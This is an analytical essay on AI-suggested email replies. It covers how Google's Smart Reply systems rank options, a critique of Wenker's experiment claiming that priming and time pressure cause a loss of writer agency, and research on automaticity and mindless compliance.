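# Priming, time pressure and the authorship of AI-suggested replies

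## What is a suggested reply, and what would it mean for it to take over a decision?

A suggested reply is a short, complete answer that software offers to an incoming message and that a person can send with a tap or a click. Google built an early version for Inbox, its former email app, and added the feature to Gmail in 2017. Microsoft, Apple and WhatsApp now have versions too. Inline suggestions are similar, but they continue the writer's own sentence at the cursor, and the writer accepts them with a key. Both save typing. Researchers disagree about whether they also shift some of the decision about what to say from the writer to the system, which some call a transfer of agency, and about whether the writer has any control over that shift.

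### One email, three answers

*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016), which describes Google's first system for suggesting replies, works through the example message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" The recipient, say a project manager checking her phone, sees three buttons under the message, labelled "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow".

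She reads the message and judges whether she is free, whether she wants to go and whether the meeting needs her. Then she chooses whether to tap a suggested reply or type her own. If she taps, most mail programs, including Outlook, put the words into a draft, which she can edit before she sends it. In Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, selecting a suggested reply sends it at once, according to Microsoft.

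That order isn't guaranteed, because the buttons sit directly below the message and she may well read them before she has formed a view. She may then judge only whether "Sure, I'll be there" will do, which is easier than working out what to answer. There is no button for offering to come for the first half hour or asking what the meeting is about.

### How the options get there

The 2016 system first filtered incoming emails with a small neural network, which estimated the probability that the recipient would answer each one from a phone. Suggestions appeared only when that probability was above a threshold. The filter excluded newsletters and emails with open-ended questions or sensitive topics, for which a short reply would be out of place. About 11% of messages passed. The early system therefore suggested replies mostly where a brief answer would have been enough anyway, which limits how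 much of anyone's decision it could have taken over.

For the messages that got through, a second, larger network, trained on past emails and their replies, picked candidate replies from a list. To make the list, the engineers took the few million sentences that occurred most often across users' mail, sorted them by meaning into clusters such as thanking or declining, and had human raters check the result. The network could have composed its own sentences, but the engineers restricted it to the list because the most likely reply was sometimes ungrammatical ("your the best!") or too intimate ("thanks hon!").

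Picking meant scoring. For each reply *r*, the network computed the probability of *r* given the original message *o*, word by word, and multiplied the results:

P(r | o) = P(r₁ | o) × P(r₂ | o, r₁) × P(r₃ | o, r₁, r₂) × …

Nearly all the top-scoring replies to the meeting email were ways of saying yes. A correction that penalised all-purpose answers pushed a bare "Yes!" out of the top ten, but all ten replies were still acceptances. So Kannan and colleagues added two rules to force variety. The system never showed two replies from the same cluster, and if the leading candidates included a positive reply but no negative one, it ran a second search through negative replies only to fill the third button. They wanted "to give the user a real choice". Without the second rule, the project manager could have accepted with one tap but would have had to type a refusal.

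Among users who tapped a button, 45% chose the first, 35% the second and 20% the third. The engineers concluded that variety was crucial, since the third button usually held the contrasting answer. But these figures cannot separate the effect of an answer's position from the effect of its content, and a "no" in first place might have drawn more taps. When the engineers switched off the variety rules, clicks fell by about 7.5% in relative terms, so the mix of options affected how often people used the menu. Click counts cannot show whether it also had a menu effect, meaning a change in what people told their correspondents that follows only from which options are on offer.

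A year later Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, described a much faster scorer. It converts the email into one list of numbers and every stored reply into another, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The replies' lists never change, so a computer can prepare them in advance. The new scorer had the opposite fault to the old one: it leaned towards long, specific answers. For "Did you manage to print the document?" it produced "It's printed", "I have printed it" and "Yes, all done". The engineers then added a bonus for replies that are common in general, whatever the email:

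S_final(x, y) = S_match(x, y) + α log P(y)

Here S_match measures how well reply *y* fits email *x*, P(y) is the probability of *y* in ordinary language, and α sets the weight of the bonus. With the bonus, the options became "Yes, I did", "Yes, it's done" and "No, I didn't".

The engineers tuned α in live experiments using the acceptance rate, which is how often people use a suggestion when one is offered. The new scorer reached 67% of the old system's rate without the bonus and 88% with it, and further changes raised this to 104%. This is a sensible way to build a product that people use, but a click counts as a success whether or not the suggestion matches the counterfactual reply, meaning what the same person would have sent had no suggestion appeared. People may often click a generic "Yes, I did" because most of them would have typed it anyway, or because it is close enough and already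 there.

### What has changed by 2026

The newest systems compose replies freely instead of choosing them from a fixed list. Google's *Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies* (2024) announced longer options for occasions when "Sounds good to me!" is too little. Gemini is Google's family of language models, which generate text in small pieces, each time computing which piece is likely to come next given everything in the input. The network of 2016 worked on the same principle, but the model, the replies and above all the input have grown, and the input now includes the user's own past writing. Gmail's product head told Fortune (2026) that the software analyses a person's old emails for style, greetings and sign-offs, and also for "what's going on in your life".

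Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, which introduced the current Suggested Replies in January 2026, gives the example of an aunt who asks whether to bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering. One click produces a draft in the user's tone, which the user can refine. Such a draft contains more than a button marked "yes", so there is also more for the user to correct. It may contain a yes to the cake, a thank-you to the aunt and a particular level of warmth. The user would otherwise have had to decide on each of these, or at least supply it.

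Imitating a person's style brings a suggestion's wording closer to what they would have written unaided, but does not guarantee the same answer. Researchers are now trying to predict how a person would reply to a particular contact. *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications* (2026) tested a system that combined a language model with a user's habits towards each contact. On average, its predictions were closer to people's real replies than those of the same model without the habits. The test covered 216 emails by eight users from the archive of the energy company Enron. It compared each prediction only with the reply the person sent, although most emails allow several, and it used automatic scores rather than human judges. The results are therefore weak evidence that software can predict what someone would have answered.

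The products differ in how much the writer does before the system's words appear, and with suggested replies the writer does nothing. Gmail offers them in English on the web and on phones. For personal accounts without a paid plan, they are available only in the United States, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*. Microsoft shows three short responses in Outlook and lets users turn them off. Apple (2026) announced in June that, starting in the fall, Smart Reply in Mail and Messages could draw on the user's writing style, using models it built with Google. Çelebi (2026) reported in *WhatsApp introduces AI-generated suggested replies for private chats* that WhatsApp added generated replies in March.

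Other tools require the writer to act first. WhatsApp says its older Writing Help rewords a message that the user has already begun. In Microsoft's new Outlook, the user picks a proposed theme or describes the message, and the Copilot assistant then writes a full draft. Gmail's "Help me write" starts from the user's instruction. Google began extending it to all adult Workspace users on 10 November, switched on by default (Google, 2026). According to Google's internal data, 70% of business users of "Help me write" take the model's suggestion. This figure is easy to misread as an acceptance rate, but it is the share of users who take suggestions rather than the share of suggestions taken, and it concerns drafts that users had requested.

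### Three things called agency

Suppose the project manager taps "Sure, I'll be there". Whether the system has taken over her decision depends on which of three meanings of "agency" we use.

Power of decision is the degree to which the sent message depends on the writer's own judgement. Sense of agency is the feeling that one is the cause of an action and its result. Authorship is the credit a person has when she or others regard her as the source of the text. Usage of these terms varies. *Who Wrote this?* (Wenker, 2023), a study of suggested replies at work, defines human agency as power of decision together with power of action, the ability to carry out the decision.

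Authorship of the wording, power over the decision, the sense of agency and credit for the reply can easily occur without one another. On Monday the project manager checks her calendar, finds a clash and taps "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". Software supplied every word, so her authorship of the wording is doubtful, but the decision was entirely hers, because she would have tapped something else had her calendar been empty. On Tuesday she has half an hour free and, left to herself, would have written that she could come for the first part. Instead she taps "Sure, I'll be there", which leaves out her condition because no button offered it. She had less power over the decision, yet she feels that she has answered, and her colleague thinks so too. On Wednesday, in Teams, she brushes a button while putting her phone away and accidentally sends an acceptance. She exercised no judgement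 and feels no agency over the message, but her colleague still expects her at the meeting.

A reply that differs from the counterfactual one may still be her own decision. If the third button reminds her that she is allowed to decline, and she thinks it over and does, the suggestion has changed her answer, but the answer still rests on her judgement, as it would if she had taken good advice. The worrying case is Tuesday's, in which her reply would have followed the menu even though her reasons favoured a different answer.

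When a sender uses AI help, other people may still hold the sender fully responsible for the message, or they may shift some of the responsibility away. Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020) point out in *AI-Mediated Communication* that readers still blamed the sender for spelling errors after spellcheckers arrived. They also cite an early experiment by Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung, in which people whose conversations had gone badly held their partners less responsible if suggested replies had been used.

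### Priming, automatic, time pressure

Three terms from psychology carry most of the argument that suggestions take over decisions.

Priming occurs when exposure to one thing changes how a person later responds to a related thing. If the project manager taps none of the buttons but types "Sure" instead of "OK" because she has just read "Sure" on one of them, the button has primed her. Wenker uses the word more broadly, for any case in which suggestions determine a reply that would otherwise have been different. This includes tapping a button merely because it is handy.

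Psychologists call a process automatic when it is unintended, unnoticed, effortless or hard to stop. An act can have one of these features without the others, as when a practised driver changes gear without effort but on purpose.

A person is under time pressure when they have less time for a task than they would otherwise take, and they feel the shortage. Someone who has a minute to write a reply that takes ten seconds is not under time pressure, even if the rest of their day is full.

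### Two opening positions

Hancock and colleagues treat the writer as a principal who delegates some authority to an agent, as a client does to a lawyer. They hold that with suggested replies the principal "retains substantial agency", because the writer can pick a message, change its wording or ignore them all. They make this point as part of a proposed scale of autonomy, at the far end of which software conducts a conversation with hardly any input from the sender. Compared with that, a menu of three replies leaves a great deal to the writer. Their claim concerns what the design permits, and they do not measure what people do in practice. Vendors make the same claim. Microsoft's *Draft reply emails using Copilot Chat* tells users "You remain in control" and leaves them to review, edit and send the draft themselves. In Teams, a tap sends the message, so the writer can choose or ignore a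 suggestion but cannot edit it.

The opposing view is that the sender's choice is less free than it looks. Wenker, who bases a theory of "loss of agency" on this view, argues that lack of time, complacency and too much trust in automation can keep people from thinking about the best answer, and that priming can sway them without their noticing. Being able to edit a suggestion does little for someone who never considers editing it. Hancock and colleagues give this view some support when they write that Gmail's three options prime the words and syntax of a reply whether or not the sender uses them. If they are right, ignoring the suggestions does not prevent them from influencing the reply. Kannan and colleagues had thought it might be better to show suggestions slightly too often, because an unused one does very little harm. They were counting clutter and computing time, and did not include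 any effect on what the sender then types.

Haste and habit also shape self-written text, the words that people type themselves rather than accept from a system. It is therefore fair to compare the project manager's tap with what she would have typed in the same corridor, which might well have been "Yes, I can", and not with the answer she might have given at a desk with ten minutes to spare.

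## What did the experiment behind the loss-of-agency claim find?

In July 2022 Wenker tested his theory on 346 employees of two German companies, who answered twelve work emails and could use suggested replies. People who saw more positive suggestions sent more positive replies, and people who had only seconds to answer sent the most positive replies. He concluded that suggested replies take away some of writers' agency, through priming and under time pressure. The results show that the suggestions affected what people sent, but not that priming was the reason. People sent most of the replies by clicking a suggestion, and someone who clicks a more positive suggestion sends a more positive reply whether or not they were primed.

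### Why Wenker calls it a loss

People can rely on a tool without giving up a decision to it. In Wenker's example, someone who sets an ordinary alarm clock for seven has still decided when to get up. If the clock instead calculates the best moment for their sleep, they have knowingly handed over that decision, trusting that the time will be good enough. Wenker calls this a controlled transfer of agency. He thinks suggested replies can cause an uncontrolled transfer, which may be only partial, and he calls it a "loss" because the person lacks that control.

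Wenker treats priming as a mediator of the transfer. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* describes a mediator as an intermediary process by which a cause affects an outcome. Wenker thinks that an employee who has to say whether they will attend a meeting, and sees only very positive suggestions, may subconsciously take a positive answer to be the most appropriate one. Since he regards priming as nonconscious, he infers that writers can hardly control it.

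His model also includes three moderators, time pressure, complacency and automation bias, which make the loss larger or smaller. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than one should, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* adds that this neglect has to lead to failures. Automation bias is the habit of using a system's output instead of searching carefully for information. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition, under which this habit also results in errors. People miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or they follow a wrong recommendation. The project manager would make the second kind of error if she tapped "Yes, I can" without checking her calendar and the meeting clashed with another.

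Wenker could test only time pressure, not complacency or automation bias, because the two companies' works councils, which represent the employees, did not agree to questions that might touch on anyone's work performance.

He also had to decide how to measure agency. Asking people whether they felt in charge would not work if the theory is right, because a writer primed by a suggestion without noticing may still feel fully in charge. So he looked for a skew in the sentiment of the replies, meaning how positive or negative they were. He argued that conceptual priming works through meaning and that sentiment is an important part of what a business message means. He reasoned that if the suggestions shift the sentiment of replies, they have skewed writers' decisions, and that if they have skewed those decisions, writers have lost some power to decide.

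### Twelve emails, three groups

The manufacturing company's head of sales gave Wenker the anonymised content of his last 20 emails. Wenker shortened them so that people would not abandon the survey, sent them to a new email account and recorded the suggested replies. The software suggested replies to fourteen of the emails, and he used the twelve that did not duplicate one another. He therefore tested suggestions only on emails that the software had classified as suitable for a short answer, as it would in an ordinary inbox.

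Wenker also needed suggestions that did not come from software, so five employees of the software company wrote three short, typical replies to each email. He grouped these by meaning and kept the three most common.

He then randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. One group saw the human-written suggestions, another saw the AI suggestions, and a third saw the AI suggestions but had only a few seconds for each email. Everyone could type their own answer instead. The survey shuffled the order of the buttons, so the effect of an answer's position could be separated from the effect of its content, which wasn't possible with Google's click figures.

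Wenker scored sentiment with a Google service that rates a text from −1.0 (negative) to 1.0 (positive). Google Cloud's *Natural Language API Basics* gives 0.8 as a sample score for a clearly positive text and 0.1 for a neutral one. Wenker scored the suggestions and every reply that people sent, whether clicked or typed.

| | Human-written suggestions | AI suggestions | AI suggestions, a few seconds to answer |
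|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentiment offered | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Average sentiment sent | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Acceptance rate, all emails | 92.1% | 87.4% | 83.0% |
| Acceptance rate, email 6 | 88.9% | 66.6% | 59.4% |
| Acceptance rate, email 7 | 91.6% | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| Acceptance rate, email 8 | 83.3% | 69.6% | 54.0% |

All three differences in the sentiment of the sent replies were statistically significant (p < 0.01, by a standard test for comparing several averages). The test accounts for variation between people but not between emails. All twelve emails came from one sales manager's inbox, and each had only one AI menu and one human menu, so other emails might well have produced a larger or smaller gap.

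### Does the gap show priming?

Participants sent between 83% and 92% of the replies by clicking a button, which sends the text shown on it. The three groups' replies could therefore have differed in positivity even without priming. Wenker reasoned that they would have been equally positive without it, which would be true if everybody had typed.

Suppose that everyone in two groups wants to say yes. In one group, the only yes button reads "Yes, that works" and scores 0.4. In the other, it reads "Sure, happy to!" and scores 0.7. Everyone clicks yes, so the second group's replies score 0.3 higher, even though the suggestions haven't influenced anyone's thinking. This difference is a menu effect, which can occur without priming.

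In the experiment, the AI suggestions were 0.19 more positive on average than the human-written ones. Without time pressure, the replies people sent differed by 0.11. If people had clicked suggestions at random, at the acceptance rates Wenker found, the gap would have been between 0.15 and 0.20, assuming that typed replies were equally positive in both groups and not negative on average. Clicking alone is therefore more than enough to produce the difference he observed, without any priming.

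Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos distinguished these possibilities in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018). They studied restaurant reviews that people wrote on a phone keyboard with a suggestion bar, which offered words and phrases to tap. They wrote that a suggestion might affect a review because it is easy to enter or because it reminds the writer of something worth mentioning. It might also "prime" the writer by serving as an example of what sort of writing is expected. Only priming resembles the mechanism in Wenker's model, and his experiment cannot separate it from the convenience of tapping a suggestion.

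Wenker could still call a menu effect "priming", because he uses the word so broadly that the effect counts almost by definition. But that would not support calling it an uncontrolled loss of agency, because his argument for that depends on priming being nonconscious. Someone who reads three buttons and clicks one that will do may be fully conscious of what they are doing.

A more general problem is that Wenker varied the menu and measured the replies, but inferred the step between them. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* points out that even measuring such a step gives only correlational evidence about it if the experiment varies just the cause. To show that the step matters, researchers have to vary it too.

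### What the typed replies would have to look like

Typed replies could provide better evidence. If people who typed their own answers wrote more positively after seeing the AI menu than after seeing the human one, clicking on suggestions could not explain the difference. Roughly one reply in eight was typed, if the groups were about the same size. But Wenker reports only one average for each group, which combines clicked and typed replies.

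Still, some simple arithmetic on his figures limits what the typed replies can have been like. Call the acceptance rate *a*. The average sentiment sent is a weighted average of accepted and typed replies:

sent = a × accepted + (1 − a) × typed

Suppose that people clicked without any preference for positive or negative buttons, so that the replies they accepted were on average as positive as the suggestions they saw. We can then put the offered sentiment in place of "accepted" and solve for the typed replies:

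typed = (sent − a × offered) / (1 − a)

- Human-written suggestions: (0.47 − 0.921 × 0.36) / 0.079 ≈ 1.75
- AI suggestions: (0.58 − 0.874 × 0.55) / 0.126 ≈ 0.79
- AI suggestions with a few seconds to answer: (0.64 − 0.830 × 0.55) / 0.170 ≈ 1.08

The scale ends at 1, so 1.75 and 1.08 are impossible. In those two groups, the replies that people accepted must have been more positive than the average suggestion. The obvious explanation is that people picked the more positive of the three buttons. Or they may have clicked mostly on emails where all the buttons were positive and typed their answers to the others. That might explain the result for the hurried group, whose acceptance rate varied from 54% on one email to 100% on another. It is a poor explanation for the group with human-written suggestions, because those people clicked nearly every time and their few typed replies would have had to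 score 1.39 points higher than the average button under the same emails.

A value of 0.79 for the unhurried AI group is possible but unlikely. It would make the typed replies about as positive as Google's example of a clearly positive text. Nearly half of those replies answered emails 6, 7 and 8, which called for details such as an arrival time, and a reply like "I'll be there at two" is not especially positive. People in this group probably tended to choose the more positive buttons as well.

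The participants were choosing among the options, and in every group they sent replies that were more positive than the menu's average. This could be ordinary politeness towards a customer. It could also be priming, if the menu's cheerful tone made the most cheerful button look right, and the clicks would be the same in either case.

Even a separate average for the typed replies would need careful interpretation. The groups typed at different rates and on different emails, so the people who typed in each group may not be comparable. Wenker also found that a few participants had entered a suggestion word for word in the text box, sometimes joining two into one reply, so some typed replies were not really self-written. He reads this as a deliberate attempt to keep control. If so, his measure doesn't detect it, because a copied sentence gets the same sentiment score as a clicked one.

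### Is a more positive reply a different decision?

Wenker's use of Google's tool differs in an important way from that of Arnold and colleagues, although he says the two are identical. Arnold and colleagues used the tool only to check that their two sets of suggestions differed in sentiment. They had people rate the finished reviews sentence by sentence, separately for positive and negative content. Wenker used the tool to score the replies themselves, and it gave each one a single number.

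Google Cloud warns that a sentiment score near zero may mean that a text contains little emotion or that its positive and negative parts cancel out. The score also measures emotional leaning, not what the writer has agreed to. "Yes, I can" and "Sure, I'll be there" commit the project manager to the same meeting, even if one sounds warmer. "Thank you so much for thinking of me, but I can't come" is a refusal full of positive words.

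This matters because a group's average can rise in two ways. More people may say yes, which would mean the menu affected what they decided. Or the same people may say yes more warmly, which would mean it affected only their wording, and that is a question of authorship more than of the power to decide.

Wenker's description of the menus suggests that warmth played a large part. He reports that 86% of the AI suggestions were positive and 14% negative, against 78% positive, 5% neutral and 17% negative for the human-written ones. With three suggestions for each of twelve emails, that is 31 positive suggestions out of 36 in the AI set and 28 in the human set. Three extra positive suggestions cannot account for the whole 0.19 difference between the averages, so much of it must come from AI suggestions that were more strongly positive than their human-written counterparts.

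No group chose from a neutral set of replies. The average reply was positive in all three groups, so the change from 0.47 to 0.58 was from positive to somewhat more positive. Finding out whether anyone's decision had changed would require reading the replies and recording what each one promised, accepted or refused.

### No group without suggestions

To detect a transfer of agency, it helps to know what people would have sent without suggestions. Wenker considered including a group that saw none, but decided against it because that group would have had no offered sentiment to measure. He could still have measured the sentiment of what they sent, which he needed for his argument.

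Without a group that wrote replies unaided, Wenker's experiment can only compare AI suggestions with human-written ones. If these employees' unaided replies would have averaged 0.58 for positivity, the AI suggestions didn't change the average, and the human-written ones made replies less positive. If the unaided average would have been 0.47, the AI suggestions caused the whole difference. Wenker's data fit both explanations equally well. And if the human-written suggestions also shifted replies, the effect isn't specific to AI, since a colleague's list of stock answers would do the same.

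The two menus also differed in more than sentiment. Employees of one of the companies wrote the human suggestions, and Wenker thinks people accepted these more often because they were better. A difference in how well the menus fit the emails may by itself lead to different replies.

Another difficulty is that Wenker's instructions gave participants guidance about sentiment, which was the thing he wanted to measure. He told them to answer according to their own assessment and, if in doubt, to give an answer that was neutral to moderately agreeing. All three groups got the same guidance, so it does not by itself explain why they differed. But "moderately agreeing" would have led people to warmer words on the AI menu than on the human one, because the AI menu's agreeing buttons were warmer. People with a few seconds per email also had more reason to be in doubt, and so to follow the instruction,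 than people who could take their time. This may explain part of the hurried group's extra positivity.

Wenker's participants may also have wanted to please. They were answering mock customer emails at their employers' request, which gave them good reason to sound agreeable. A head of human resources and a sales director recruited them by email, and their supervisors asked them to answer as realistically as possible. Arnold and colleagues considered the wish to please the experimenter the strongest threat to applying their own results outside the study. They called their suggestions "shortcuts" and stressed typing speed so that people would not take the suggestions as hints about what to write. Wenker instead considers whether his participants took the task seriously, and argues that they probably did because they often rejected unsuitable suggestions.

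### What did time pressure do?

The cleanest comparison in the experiment is between the two AI groups, which saw the same emails and buttons and differed only in the time allowed. Replies from the hurried group scored 0.64, compared with 0.58 for the other group. Wenker takes this as support for his hypothesis that time pressure leads to a loss of agency.

The experiment shows that hurried people answered more positively, but not that the suggestions influenced them more, as they would have if time pressure were a moderator. To test that, Wenker would have needed a fourth group that saw the human-written suggestions and had only a few seconds to answer. If hurry had also raised that group's scores by 0.06, the most likely conclusion would be that people in a hurry are slightly more agreeable whichever suggestions they see. If it had raised them less, or lowered them, the sentiment of the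 suggestions would seem more important.

The acceptance rates make the hypothesis harder to defend. If hurry makes people hand over decisions, one would expect them to accept more suggestions under time pressure, but they accepted fewer (83.0%, compared with 87.4% without time pressure).

About three quarters of that fall comes from the three emails in the table. Email 6 asked the recipient to confirm an arrival and give the time, which no general suggestion could do. Email 7 contained an indirect second question, and email 8 asked two questions directly. On the other nine emails, the average acceptance rate fell only from about 91% to 90%. When the email thanked the recipient for some documents, everyone in the hurried group accepted a suggestion, most often "You're welcome!"

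Wenker concludes that people became pickier under time pressure. They clicked suggestions that fitted about as often as other participants did, but when a suggestion did not quite fit, they typed their own answer rather than spend time considering it. One of the eight participants he interviewed told him, "I refuse to send half-correct answers", no matter how little time there was. Wenker takes this as a sign that some people resisted both the time pressure and the loss of agency.

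This fits emails 6 and 8 well, since the unhurried group accepted suggestions for them only about two thirds of the time. It fits email 7 less well. Wenker uses acceptance as a rough indicator of a suggestion's quality and puts the threshold for pickiness a little above 80%. But people with enough time accepted the suggestions for email 7 90.9% of the time, more than their average over all twelve emails. By that indicator the suggestions were good, yet acceptance fell by 18 percentage points under time pressure, the largest fall of the three. Email 7 drops towards his threshold only because he sorts the emails by the average of both groups, so the fall under time pressure helps classify it as a poor one.

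Perhaps unhurried people looked at the three buttons for email 7 and clicked one that was good enough, while hurried people started typing before they had read them all. The hurried people would then have been less inclined to spend time on the suggestions, not pickier about them. Whether hurry favours clicking depends partly on how long it takes to read the options compared with typing a short answer.

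Some interviewees also rejected suggestions because they found the wording too informal for work, a reason that has little to do with time. *Do we really want AI answering on our behalf?* (2024), a study of students, similarly found that they often dismissed suggested replies as too casual for professional messages, but also as too formal for family and friends. They tended to accept suggestions when they only wanted to confirm that they had received and understood a message. People who reject a suggestion as too casual or too formal are judging its tone, which Wenker's theory predicts suggestions will influence.

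### Gains as well as losses

Wenker describes the relationship between the writer's agency and the software's as a non-zero-sum game. Each can replace the other, but they can also strengthen each other, like members of a team. He bases this partly on what participants wrote about suggested replies at the end of the survey.

Some of the comments do sound like people handing over part of the decision. One participant wrote that you no longer have to read the emails so carefully, and another that you don't have to think about the answers yourself. Wenker treats these comments as signs of complacency and automation bias. They are only weak signs, because both terms refer to carelessness that leads to mistakes. Skimming a thank-you note and clicking "You're welcome!" is not careless, and the experiment had no right or wrong answers that could reveal mistakes.

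Other participants described benefits. One said the suggestions made the sender's meaning immediately clear. Others mentioned help with wording, faster and friendlier contact with customers, and support for people writing in a non-native language.

These benefits are hard to reconcile with Wenker's measure of agency. An employee might want to thank a customer warmly but not know enough German to do it well. She clicks a suggested reply that is warmer than the one she would have typed and closer to what she wanted to say. If the suggestions raise the sentiment of her replies in this way, Wenker's measure counts the increase as a loss of agency.

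## Is accepting a suggestion an automatic act?

Psychologists have long doubted that speed, lack of thought and lack of control go together. Wenker's step from "nonconscious" to "hard to control" sounds natural because people use "automatic" to mean all three. If these properties don't go together, a quick tap doesn't show that the writer didn't mean to accept the suggestion, didn't notice what swayed her or couldn't have stopped.

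### Four features that can come apart

In a 1994 chapter, the social psychologist John Bargh divided automaticity into four features. Awareness is whether a person notices a process, including what set it off and how it affects them. Intention is whether they start it on purpose. Efficiency is how little attention it needs, which affects whether it can run while they are busy with something else. Control is whether they can stop it once it has started, or override its result. Bargh argued that most of the processes social psychologists study are automatic in some of these respects and not in others.

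The project manager goes through two such mixtures in about a second. When she sees "Sure, I'll be there", she is aware of reading it, but the reading is unintended and hard to stop, because a practised reader can hardly look at a few familiar words without taking them in. Then she taps the button on purpose and with little effort, though she could still stop herself.

In *Automaticity*, Agnes Moors and Jan De Houwer (2006) concluded that the features of automatic processes can, for the most part, be separated in principle. They recommended studying each feature separately and treating it as a matter of degree. Tapping "Thanks!" takes less attention than typing it, and typing it takes less than writing an apology. On this view, it makes little sense to call a tap automatic without saying in what respect and compared with what.

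### Are there two kinds of thinking?

A simpler and much better-known picture divides thinking into a fast, effortless kind and a slower, effortful kind, often called System 1 and System 2. According to *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, this distinction has been prominent in research on human thinking since the 1960s. In its popular form, System 1 is also unintended, unconscious and uncontrollable, and System 2 is the opposite. If that were true, timing a tap would be enough to tell whether the writer meant it.

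David Melnikoff and Bargh criticized this view in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). They argued that nobody has shown that the features occur together as two types, so an unconscious process may be no more likely to be unintended than a conscious one. They also gave examples of processes that mix features from the two lists.

One example is a well-known puzzle that *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think of 10 cents, although the answer is 5. No experiment has made a different wrong answer, such as 8 or 13 cents, come to mind first, so in that sense the response is uncontrollable. But it is also intentional, because it occurs only to people who are trying to solve the puzzle. The project manager's sense that "Yes, I can" will do might be similar.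 She can't choose whether the reply seems good enough, but she wouldn't have that sense if she weren't trying to answer the email.

Defenders of the two-types view replied that Melnikoff and Bargh had attacked a version they no longer held. Evans and Stanovich (2013) proposed that fast, autonomous Type 1 processes supply a default response, which stands unless Type 2 reasoning intervenes. Type 2 reasoning differs from Type 1 in supporting hypothetical thinking and relying heavily on working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018), a group that includes Evans and Stanovich, argued that the theory needs only one such feature to separate the two types, and that the other features don't have to vary with it.

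Melnikoff and Bargh answered in *The Insidious Number Two* that a defining feature unrelated to any other feature predicts nothing. They also quoted the defenders' own papers, which repeatedly describe Type 1 processes as fast and undemanding, and in one case as unconscious. These quotations damage the defence, but the complaint about predictions goes too far. A process that relies on working memory should be impaired when people have to remember a string of digits at the same time, and researchers can test that.

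The dispute matters less for suggested replies than one might expect, because neither side accepts the inference that Wenker needs. Melnikoff and Bargh suspect that the features are completely unrelated, and their opponents say that nobody should assume they occur together. So even if priming is nonconscious, that doesn't settle whether writers can control its effects. A writer who doesn't know that cheerful buttons influence her can still make it a rule to reread every message before she sends it.

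### An empty reason at the photocopier

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) is the classic evidence that people can handle whole conversations without thinking. An experimenter in a New York university library waited until someone was about to put money into the copier, then asked to go first with 5 or 20 pages. Some of the 120 people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favour counted as small if the person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer.

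| Share who let the experimenter go first | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people asked for a small favour followed a script, roughly "favour plus reason, so comply", without taking in the reason. When the favour was large, they started to think, and an empty reason no longer worked. If the same is true of email, we would expect people to accept stock replies without much thought when little depends on the answer, and to pay attention when more does.

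The experiment is too small to support much. For small favours, 14 out of 15 people agreed after the empty reason, compared with 9 out of 15 after none, a difference of five people. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that this difference of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14, so it is only just over two standard errors from zero. The claim that the empty reason works for small favours but not for large ones is even less certain, because it rests on a 33-point difference with a standard error of 19. When small and large favours are combined, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one, so on those figures people did respond to what the reason was.

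The design also had problems. A man who knew the hypotheses ran half of the sessions. The size of the favour depended partly on how many pages people had brought, so those asked for large favours may have differed from the others in other ways too.

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the experiment with different wording. In her first study, fewer people agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". People who were listening only for a "because" would have treated the two alike. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, also failed to reproduce the original result. They were not exact repetitions, so they don't refute it, but they suggest that people listen to the reason even when the request is only to use a photocopier. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not",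 a much weaker claim than the popular version, which holds that any reason beginning with "because" is enough to make people agree.

A less famous experiment in the same paper is closer to office email. Langer and colleagues collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets and found that 68% were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked only for its own return, to a room that did not exist. Nine of the ten who received it as an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 60% of those who received it in a less familiar form. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Most secretaries returned even the unfamiliar versions, so the usual wording can't be the whole explanation. Returning a stray sheet takes almost no effort, and somebody might need it. Langer and colleagues admit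 that people in such studies may be thinking, but about something other than what the researchers had in mind.

That caution also applies to Wenker's results. His hurried group tended to click a button for the thank-you email and type an answer to the one about the arrival time. People would have done this whether they were following a script or reading every word.

### Three ways of accepting

Accepting a suggestion can mean different things. The project manager might tap "Thanks!" when a colleague sends her the minutes of a meeting. She might type "I think the new office layout" and accept an inline suggestion that adds "will help us work together". Or she might press the accept key because grey text has appeared, without reading it.

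| | Tapping "Thanks!" | Accepting the opinion | Pressing the key without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is she aware of it? | Yes, though perhaps not of why that button appealed to her | Of the sentence, yes; of any effect on her view, unknown | Of the keypress, usually; of the words, no |
| Does she intend it? | Yes, unless her finger slips | The sentence, yes; a change of view, unknown | The keypress, usually; those particular words, no |
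| Is it effortless? | Almost | Unknown; it depends on whether she checks that she agrees | Yes |
| Is it hard to stop? | No | The keypress, no; an effect on her view, unknown | Unknown; a practised press may come too fast |

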